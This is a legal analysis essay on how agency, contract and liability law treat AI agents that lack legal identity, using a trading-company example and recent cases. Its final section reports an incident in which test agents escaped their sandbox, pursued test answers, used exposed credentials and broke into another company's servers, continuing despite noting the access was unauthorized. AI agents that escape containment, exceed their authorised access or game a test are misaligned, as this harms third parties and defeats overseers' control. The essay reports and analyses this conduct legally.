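# What follows when AI agents have no legal identity of their own

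## What it means for an AI agent to have no legal identity

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human supervision. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can take an instruction such as "restock the warehouse for under $20,000", break it into steps and carry them out with tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet, an email account and a payment card. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, picks each step after reading the result of the last one. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that such plans require the software to enter into transactions and commercial relationships. But an agent that orders printer paper cannot own the paper or owe money for it, because courts do not recognise the agent as a person. A human or company has to hold the rights and owe the debts.

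AI agents already buy things, on a small but fast-growing scale. Forter, a fraud-prevention company that screens orders for a large network of online shops, reports in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that orders from AI agents during the 2026 Thanksgiving sales ran at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. These orders averaged $218, against $98 for purchases that people made directly. The growth started from a tiny base, however. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times report cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). That is roughly 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed in total over the same days a year earlier. *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) gives a broader estimate of less than 1% of transactions.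 Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle the transaction.

### Why the legal word "agent" does not fit

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, such as an employee who orders supplies or a broker who sells a client's shares. The person the agent acts for is the principal, and anyone who deals with either of them is the counterparty. The standard American definition comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law by a body of judges, professors and practitioners. Courts consult it often, though it does not bind them. Section 1.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning one that carries a duty of loyalty. The relationship arises when the principal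 shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

Computer scientists use the word "agent" much more loosely than lawyers do. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, take the computer-science definition from the field's standard textbook, where a rational agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and selects the action it expects to score best on a given performance measure. Under this definition, a chess program is an agent, and no one has to consent to anything. Desai and Riedl compared the two theories and found that the computer-science one has no counterpart to the duty of loyalty or the rules on conflicts of interest.

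Under comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, however capable it is. DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that both roles require a legal person, which is a human or an entity that can hold rights and owe obligations in its own name. Corporations, other recognised associations and governments qualify, but a program does not, so agency law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

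Legal agency depends on being a person and has little to do with competence. DeMott notes that a child with minimal ability can act as an agent and bind an adult principal to a contract that the child could not make alone. An AI agent may negotiate better than most adults and still not qualify. The classification also affects liability. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who goes off on a "frolic", an errand of the employee's own. DeMott rejects the same argument for a program that malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw.

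The rule is two decades old and was limited to its time: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." But recent authority has not moved away from it. Adrian McCullagh, of the University of Queensland, reviewed the agency law of the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States in a 2026 article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). He concludes that "AI agent" is a functional and technological label, not an accurate legal description. Today's systems have no legal personality, so they cannot give legal assent, take on fiduciary duties, hold property, act as trustees or bear responsibility.

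Scholars disagree about whether agency law should apply to AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) accepts the Restatement's position as the apparent consensus but observes that its drafters cited only one article in support and left out earlier work on the other side. Some dissenters argue that agency law suits AI agents well because it already deals with helpers who use discretion and sometimes defy instructions. Samir Chopra and Laurence White propose that the case for applying agency law grows with the software's autonomy. Simon Chesterman replies that agency law stops helping when software is very autonomous, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. The victim would then be left with a claim against the software. Chesterman's argument seems stronger as long as the software has no assets to pay such a claim.

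An AI agent's conduct can matter legally even though the agent has no legal status. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) distinguish status from attribution, the legal step that treats an act as the act of a particular person. A court can attribute an AI agent's order to the company that runs the agent without deciding that the agent has any legal status.

### What a human agent can lose

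An AI agent's lack of legal identity matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a human purchasing manager defrauds a supplier. The supplier can sue the employer. It can also sue the manager, because human agents remain liable for their own wrongs even when they commit them on the job, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) stress in *How to Count AIs*. A court can take the manager's savings, and perhaps a house, and can impose a fine. Lawyers can question the manager under oath, and lying could lead to a perjury charge. The employer can also dismiss the manager, who will then have to explain the dismissal when applying for other jobs.

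None of this works on an AI agent. It can control money, through a card number or the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, but it cannot own any, so someone else has to pay the fine. A claimant cannot name it as a defendant. Investigators can read the logs and question the model, but its answers are newly generated text, not testimony under oath. Dismissal has little effect when another company can start the same model an hour later under a new name, with no trace of the previous job. Kolt therefore finds it unclear how anyone could apply fines or informal social sanctions to AI agents.

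Few human purchasing managers could pay a $1 million judgment, but they know when they make a decision that their livelihood and reputation are at stake.

### A trading company and its purchasing AI agent

Suppose a small trading company with $100,000 in assets and one human owner uses an AI agent to find suppliers, negotiate prices and place orders. An outside developer built the underlying model. The company is both the deployer, because it puts the AI agent into service, and the user, because it gives the AI agent its tasks. For large orders, the AI agent starts sub-agents, which are AI agents that each handle part of the job, such as bargaining with one supplier, and shut down when they finish.

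Each year there is a 5% chance that the AI agent causes a $1 million loss to people who have no contract with the company. For instance, it might flood another firm's ordering system until the system fails. Precautions such as better testing and tighter limits on what the AI agent may do would cost $10,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%.

| Per year | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
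|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $1 million loss | 5% | 1% |
| Expected loss to strangers | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected total cost to everyone | $50,000 | $20,000 |

The $10,000 precaution would prevent $40,000 of expected harm, so anyone who had to bear the whole loss would buy it. But the loss, if it happens, is ten times what the company owns. The AI agent owns nothing, and the company's owner, as a shareholder, can lose the investment but does not ordinarily owe the company's debts. The developer is a separate legal person with its own defences.

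### Four meanings of identity

People who complain that AI agents lack an identity may mean any of four things, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Legal personality is the capacity to hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. The trading company has this capacity, but its AI agent does not. A legislature could grant it to the agent, but that would settle only the agent's legal status. Suppliers would still be unable to tell which messages came from the agent, the agent might not have a single account, and the statute might not say whether the sub-agents were part of the new legal person.

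An identifier is a label that picks out one AI agent, or one running instance of it, and can carry verified information about it. Some online shops can already check such labels. Forter lists schemes from Visa and Cloudflare in which an AI agent signs each request so that the shop can verify the source. Suppose the trading company's AI agent signs its requests while it browses a supplier's public catalogue. It then has only an identifier, since it has not logged in and owns nothing. The supplier also cannot tell from the signature whether one program or forty hold the signing key.

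Login credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, show that the holder may enter an account, but not who the holder is. If a company gives its AI agent the password to its account with a supplier, the supplier sees a familiar customer and may never learn that software placed the order. Twelve sub-agents could use that password at once. AI agents mostly shop in a similar way now. Forter found that in the last week of November 2026, 80% of their orders went through a shop's ordinary pages, where the AI agent fills in the forms as a human shopper would. The other 20% went through protocols designed for AI agents.

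Individuation is the question of which copies and parts count as one actor. For humans, the body settles it. Software is sometimes just as easy to individuate. A program that runs on one disconnected computer, with one memory and one task, is plainly a single actor, even though it has no label, login or legal status. The question becomes harder when a program is copied. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that asks its AI agent to speed up the internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in small models from another developer and consult an outside mapping service. Months later the FBI visits the household because its network has been running through a defence contractor's. The logs show that a program with a precise version and build number approved the routing, but nobody claims that program, and the small models no longer exist. The program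 supplied the build number itself, and the number doesn't settle whether the original and its seventeen copies were one actor or eighteen.

### Thin and thick identity

Whether one needs to count the copies depends on what the count is for. Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into two parts. The first, thin identity, is a reliable link from an AI agent's act to a responsible human or company. They compare it to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to tie transactions to identifiable people. An identifier can supply this link if somebody has verified who is responsible for the agent it labels. A credential sometimes supplies it by accident, because the account is in the company's name. Thin identity doesn't require an exact count of the sub-agents, as long as nobody confuses them with another company's. In the trading-company example, it would let the injured strangers trace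 a vanished sub-agent to the company and recover $100,000 of their $1 million loss.

Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting actors with stable goals, so that sanctions can be aimed at them. It requires an answer to the individuation question, and an agent would also need to have something a sanction could take away. Arbel and colleagues defend thick identity with an analogy to employment. If a shop worker commits a violent crime, the employer may have been unable to foresee it and could not have watched every worker all day, but the worker could have prevented it by not committing it. Legal systems therefore punish the worker too. Arbel and colleagues argue that developers and users, like the employer, will often be unable to predict or supervise every decision even when they are careful. As a remedy, they propose an "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans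 own and AI agents run.

Other scholars see no need to give AI agents a legal identity. Jack Balkin argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause benefits or injuries. Desai and Riedl argue that AI agents are fundamentally software, so engineers should constrain them through training and the interfaces they use rather than rely on the incentives and penalties that work on human agents.

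Much of this disagreement depends on whether an AI agent has goals steady enough for the threat of a penalty to change what it does. Arbel and colleagues think so, because developers train models at length to persist until they reach an objective, and models seem to retain that habit. The evidence that Hadfield and Koh gathered in 2025 was mixed. In several experiments, language models chose much as a textbook economic actor would, with consistent preferences, but other researchers disputed that those preferences were stable or that anyone could reliably steer them. Thin identity does not depend on the answer, because a human or a company always pays under it.

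## Who is bound by a contract an AI agent makes

If the trading company's AI agent orders $15,000 of printer paper, the supplier ordinarily has a contract with the trading company. It is harder to explain how the company agreed, since a contract forms when two parties show each other that they agree to its terms, and perhaps nobody at the company knows about the order. Lawmakers faced this problem long before language models, because businesses in the 1990s already let their computers order parts from suppliers' computers.

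### How the statutes reach the person behind the software

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has enacted. It applies to any "electronic agent", a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a human reviewing each step. The official comments class such a program as a tool, not as an agent in the sense used in agency law. Whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own.

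To be paid, a supplier first has to show that there is a contract. Under Section 14, which the West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction* carries in the same words, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or what terms they reached. An electronic agent and a human can also form one. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The trading company therefore shows its intention when it puts the AI agent to work, and doesn't need to do so again for each order.

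The supplier then has to connect the order to the company. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. A password or a signed request helps prove this, but it creates no presumption. If the company blames a hacker, the supplier may need evidence that the order came from the company's business.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, 2004), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act contains no test for attribution, so courts have to find one in other law.

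The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on international trade law adopted in July 2024, covers this question in article 7. A court first looks for a procedure that the parties agreed on, for instance in the rules of a trading platform. If there is none, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide to the law lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. For the paper order, these factors all point to the trading company, not the model's developer. The company cannot avoid attribution just because it did not expect the result.

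A model law has no force until a state enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that over 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. The Commonwealth has since written its own model law to help its members adopt the newer texts, including the one on automated contracting.

### A tool, or something like a human agent

These texts rest on the theory that an AI agent is a tool, so everything it sends counts as if its user had sent it. The user can avoid the contract only through the defences open to anyone, such as mistake.

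The rival theory borrows from agency law. A human agent binds the principal only within the agent's authority, which comes in two main forms. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do. Apparent authority exists when the counterparty reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. A purchasing manager's job title and a history of paid orders can create apparent authority, but the manager's boasts of a large budget alone cannot. Under the Restatement, a program cannot be an agent, so a court would have to apply these rules by analogy. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* left some room for this. Its drafters foresaw software that could "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

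In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from that answer ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded Moffatt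 C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision supports the tool theory, but it isn't strong authority on contracts. Air Canada never filed the contract terms it cited, and Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on. Rivers did not hold that the chatbot had made a promise binding on the airline. This matters to a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly, because reasonable care is a defence to negligence but usually not to breach of contract.

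### A mistaken price

Suppose a buyer wants 100 boxes of paper and the order goes out for 1,000. An individual who made this error on a supplier's website can undo the order under section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* if the site gave no chance to correct it and the individual reports the error promptly, returns the goods as instructed and has not benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms. But the right covers only errors that individuals make. The Act's comments treat an electronic agent's own error as a system error, which generally falls under the ordinary law of mistake. A consumer who lets an AI agent fill in the form therefore seems to give up a protection that they would have if they filled it in themselves.

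The ordinary law of mistake depends heavily on what the other side knew, so it is hard to apply when the other side is also a program. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it with a program designed by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. When the exchange had too few orders for the program to calculate a price, the program used a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency.

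In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its quoting program, which normally supplied most of the orders on the exchange. The resulting shortage of orders triggered a safeguard for customers who traded with borrowed money, and Quoine's system automatically bought ether for two of them at the best available price. That price was Boonen's fallback, about 250 times the market rate. Over 13 trades, B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

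At common law, a mistaken party escapes the contract only if the mistake concerns one of its terms and the other party actually knew of it. Singapore courts can also grant relief for fairness if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Four of the five judges held that for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. They considered the whole period from the writing of the program to the making of the contract, and asked whether Boonen knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether the program was meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority accepted this and upheld the trades. They also thought that the customers had been wrong about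 how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords" and that traders had not agreed to accept whatever a malfunction produced. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2's own reaction showed the answer, since Boonen emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "major Quoine database breakdown".

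The majority's test is poorly suited to AI agents. A language model can respond differently to the same request, and no line of its code fixes the price it will offer. Its developer may never have heard of the trading company, and the company wrote only a short instruction. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose mental state matters when such a system makes the contract without a human involved at the time. Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't require finding out what a programmer intended.

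UNCITRAL's optional article 8 comes close to Mance's approach. Under that article, the counterparty cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. UNCITRAL also considered a general rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when a machine acts, but left the matter to judges.

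Agency law would often give a similar result when a price is far from normal. A buyer who sees paper offered at a hundredth of its usual price can hardly believe that the seller authorised it. Mance raised a version of this point in passing, questioning whether Quoine had authority to bind a customer to pay bitcoin, most of which the customer did not own.

### A purchase the user forbade

The theories differ more when the price is normal but the user had forbidden the purchase. Suppose the trading company tells its AI agent to spend no more than $20,000, and the agent orders $30,000 of paper.

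If the AI agent is a tool, the company owes $30,000, because the limit was a private instruction that the supplier could not see. Article 8 would not help the company either, since the supplier neither knew nor should have known that the order was unexpected. The company might also fail the other half of Article 8's test, because language models are known to ignore instructions at times and a court could find that the company should have expected such an order.

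Under agency rules, the AI agent had no actual authority to place the order, so the result depends on what the company had led the supplier to believe. If the company gave the AI agent its account password and has paid for similar orders all year, the supplier has a good case for apparent authority, and the company still owes the money. If the order came from a new account and the company had never dealt with the supplier, the AI agent's own assurance that it could spend $30,000 would not be enough, and the company could refuse the paper.

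### A deal no human saw

Suppose the supplier also uses an AI agent, and the two systems bargain overnight and settle on a 60% discount that the supplier never approved. The deal is not invalid just because no human took part, under either section 14 or article 5 of the model law. If the AI agents are tools, the supplier has to honour the discount unless it can prove a mistake that releases it from the contract. That raises the same difficulty as *Quoine*, because no one at the trading company knew about the discount when the contract formed.

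Agency law has the same difficulty, because apparent authority requires the counterparty to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Here the trading company's staff were asleep and so had no such belief. A court could ask what a reasonable buyer would have believed after reading the messages, but that is again close to Mance's test. A court that treats the AI agents like human agents must therefore still decide whose knowledge counts.

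Businesses can settle much of this in advance by agreeing on spending limits, who is responsible for which messages, and when either side may reverse a trade. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are preparing standard terms for automated contracts between businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not approved their May 2026 working draft, but in 2025 it adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts.

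### What the counterparty loses

When a human purchasing manager exceeds the limit and the company isn't bound, the supplier can sue the manager instead. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, a person who claims to contract for a principal implicitly guarantees having the power to do so. If that is untrue, the manager owes the supplier damages, including the profit the supplier expected from the sale. The manager is not liable if the principal later ratifies the deal, if the manager gave notice of making no such guarantee, or if the supplier knew that the manager had no authority.

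An AI agent cannot owe damages, so this claim is not available against one. The table compares who bears the loss from the $30,000 order if the company refuses to ratify it.

| What the supplier knew | Human manager | AI agent as a tool | AI agent under agency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reasonably relied on the company's conduct | Company, with a claim against the manager | Company | Company |
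| It had nothing from the company to rely on, but did not know of the limit | Manager | Company | Supplier |
| It knew that the order broke the limit | Supplier | Company, unless a rule on mistake or unexpected actions releases it | Supplier |

The middle row shows the problem with applying only half of agency law. The company gets the protection of limited authority, but the supplier doesn't get the guarantee that normally comes with it. The tool theory avoids this problem by putting the loss on the company, which chose the AI agent and can restrict its payment card. That seems the better default for ordinary purchases.

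The company also loses the claim it would have had against a manager who disobeyed. When an AI agent disobeys, the company can only claim against the provider, and the terms of service can block that claim if they make the user responsible for every purchase. Those terms do not decide whether the supplier can enforce the sale, because the supplier never agreed to them.

A shopping service that runs AI agents for its customers is a legal person, unlike the AI agents themselves. UNCITRAL's guide accepts that the user of an automated system may be acting on behalf of someone else. If the service claims to buy for a customer, it could count as the customer's agent in the ordinary legal sense. A shop could then argue that the service had guaranteed that it had the customer's authority. The shop could not bring that claim against an AI agent, but it could bring it against the service, which might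 be able to pay.

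## Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm

A supplier that deals with an AI agent can protect itself in advance through contract terms. A stranger whose computers the agent crashes has no contract, so they have to use tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, and they need a legal person to sue. Courts have long handled harm from things that are not legal persons. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that a company can be responsible for harm from a manufactured product, and an owner for harm from an animal. If no legal person is responsible, the harm counts as an "act of god" and the victim bears the loss.

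### Negligence

A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a kind of harm for which courts award damages. The defendant could be a user who gave a reckless instruction, a deployer who skipped testing or a developer who left out a safeguard. The claim concerns the defendant's own carelessness, so it doesn't depend on the AI agent's legal status.

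American courts sometimes judge negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only lowers the probability, a court compares its cost with the drop in expected loss. The trading company's $10,000 precaution prevents $40,000 of expected loss, so skipping it would be negligent. The victim can probably prove causation too, because the precaution would have prevented four out of five such losses, and a civil court only needs to find that it would more likely than not have prevented this one.

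The claim fails if the company took the precaution, so anyone harmed by the remaining 1% risk of loss gets nothing. The claim can also fail if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, so this defence should weaken as more incidents become public.

Victims have a harder case when a hacker hijacks the AI agent. According to McCullagh's abstract on Legal Theory Blog, developers and deployers are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. The hacker's crime may break the chain of causation between their conduct and the harm. It also undermines *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets courts infer carelessness from the accident, because the victim may be unable to show that the defendant had exclusive control of the agent.

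### Vicarious liability and the missing wrongdoer

Vicarious liability would help victims in cases where the company had taken care. It makes an employer pay for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was not at fault. The victim has to prove that the person was an employee and committed a tort within the scope of the job.

A victim cannot prove that an AI agent committed a tort, because a tort is a breach of a legal duty and software has no legal duties. If a human purchasing manager carelessly damages a supplier's warehouse, the manager has committed a tort and the company is liable for it. If an AI agent causes the same damage, the company is not liable on that basis, because no employee has committed a tort.

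The victim also has one fewer defendant, because there is no human agent to sue. Under Section 7.01 of the Restatement, human agents are personally liable for their torts even when they act on the principal's orders. This liability gives them a reason to refuse dangerous instructions and, if harm occurs, to settle and give evidence.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose the best-known solution in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They accept that AI programs lack intentions and that the people who design, deploy and use them are the ones responsible. But many legal rules depend on what the wrongdoer intended, so they worry that people could escape liability by handing a task to software. They would therefore have courts judge AI agents by objective standards, which depend on how an actor behaved rather than what it was thinking. Examples include reasonable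 care and a presumption that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. Courts would then hold the humans and companies behind the AI agent to those standards.

The last step of the proposal can be read in two ways. A court could ask whether the AI agent behaved as a careful purchasing manager would have, and hold the company liable if the agent fell short. The company would then pay even if it had taken every sensible precaution, as an employer would for an employee's negligence. But Ayres and Balkin also describe the duty as reasonably reducing risk. If a court asks only whether the company did that, the result is close to ordinary negligence, and someone harmed by a careful company's agent still gets nothing.

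The proposal's objective standard needs something to compare the AI agent with, and a human may be the wrong choice because software avoids many human errors and makes others that no human would. Ryan Abbott argues in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that once machines are safer than people at a task, the machine's performance should set the standard for people too. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), would place legal duties directly on AI agents without making them persons, and would have developers design them to obey the law. Arbel and colleagues' point that humans cannot predict every decision is another reason not to rely on human liability alone.

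The objection that an AI agent's mistakes are hard to predict seems weaker when liability is meant to compensate victims than when it is meant to deter harm. Courts make employers pay for employees' mistakes even though employers cannot predict every one.

One American lawsuit avoids the problem because the alleged agent is a company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none. Federal discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025, the court let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether Workday discriminated.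 Mobley's theory doesn't require proof of what the software intended, because discrimination law can forbid practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, whatever their purpose.

### Defective products

In product liability, the victim sues the maker or seller and must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury. In most American states the victim does not have to prove carelessness, although design claims often depend on whether a safer design was feasible. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists the three usual claims, for defects in design, manufacture and warnings. All three depend on whether a court classifies the software as a product.

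American courts are still working out who is liable when an AI system causes harm, mainly in cases about chatbots. In February 2026 a California judge ordered that a group of lawsuits against OpenAI be coordinated (Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) shows how lawyers deal with the uncertainty by pleading both strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and missing warnings. A ruling that a chatbot is a product would help the victims of AI agents, but they would still have to prove a defect, and one bad action may not be enough when a system's responses vary.

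The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the link is likely. When judging whether a product is defective, they consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A security weakness can count as a defect, so the directive could help some victims of hacked AI agents.

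Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for business, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. A firm whose ordering system fails under a flood of messages therefore cannot claim under it.

A second measure, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants prove negligence by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so that October. Victims who must prove fault still depend on each member state's national law.

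### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Some activities are so dangerous that anyone who carries them out is liable for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Blasting with explosives is the standard example, and a similar rule applies to people who keep wild animals. The victim has to prove only that the defendant carried out the activity and that its characteristic danger caused the harm.

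Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities suits AI agents badly at present. American courts generally require a highly significant risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, and they exclude activities in common use. Software that orders paper poses no such risk and is in common use. Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should treat the training and deployment of the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. McCullagh would leave the change to legislatures, and suggests they consider strict liability by statute or compulsory insurance because existing law leaves victims of hacked AI systems without a remedy.

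### What AB 316 changes

Under California's statute AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes this central rule.

The statute bars a company from arguing that it escapes liability because the AI agent acted alone. It does not create a new claim, so the victim still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. The company can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. For example, it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the AI agent did, using much of the same evidence it would have used to argue that the agent acted alone.

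Bills in Congress would go further. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. In October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy unveiled the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make the companies behind AI agents liable when the agents hack into other people's systems, according to *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026). Either bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

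### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use to share models and datasets. The incident is a useful test of the law because the company running the agents was known and able to pay.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the incident happened. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the AI agents could install software through an internal package service. They found flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet and to leave each other messages.

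Some AI agents then looked for the test's answers elsewhere. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online. Over the next two days, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws and gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face servers. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. The effort was pointless, because many of the agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

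As the public broadcaster KQED observed, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. Its first statement, published the next day, attributed the incident to its own models, which were running with reduced refusals for hacking requests (OpenAI, 2026).

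OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so there was no other company in that chain to blame. Its August account contains much of what a negligence claim would need. A team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised internet access and messages in late May. OpenAI had not applied its usual production safeguards to the test, and it later found that the normal ChatGPT set-up could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that no human had directed such actions, but that the incident "should never have occurred".

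A negligence claim against OpenAI could still fail. OpenAI could point to the exposed credentials and the unknown flaws in other companies' software, and argue that its staff understood the warning signs only in hindsight. A product liability claim looks less promising, because OpenAI had not put its internal model on the market and Hugging Face was not its customer.

Hugging Face has not brought the claim itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He also asked for complete records of what the AI agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

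On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama later issued a subpoena, a legal order to provide information. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama was investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws.

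On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST alleges that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It relies on California's computer-crime statute and cites AB 316 to pre-empt the argument that the AI agents acted alone. Because it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, it had to show an injury of its own, and it pointed to the dozens of staff hours it had spent on the incident. It seeks a court order forbidding further unauthorised access (an injunction) rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

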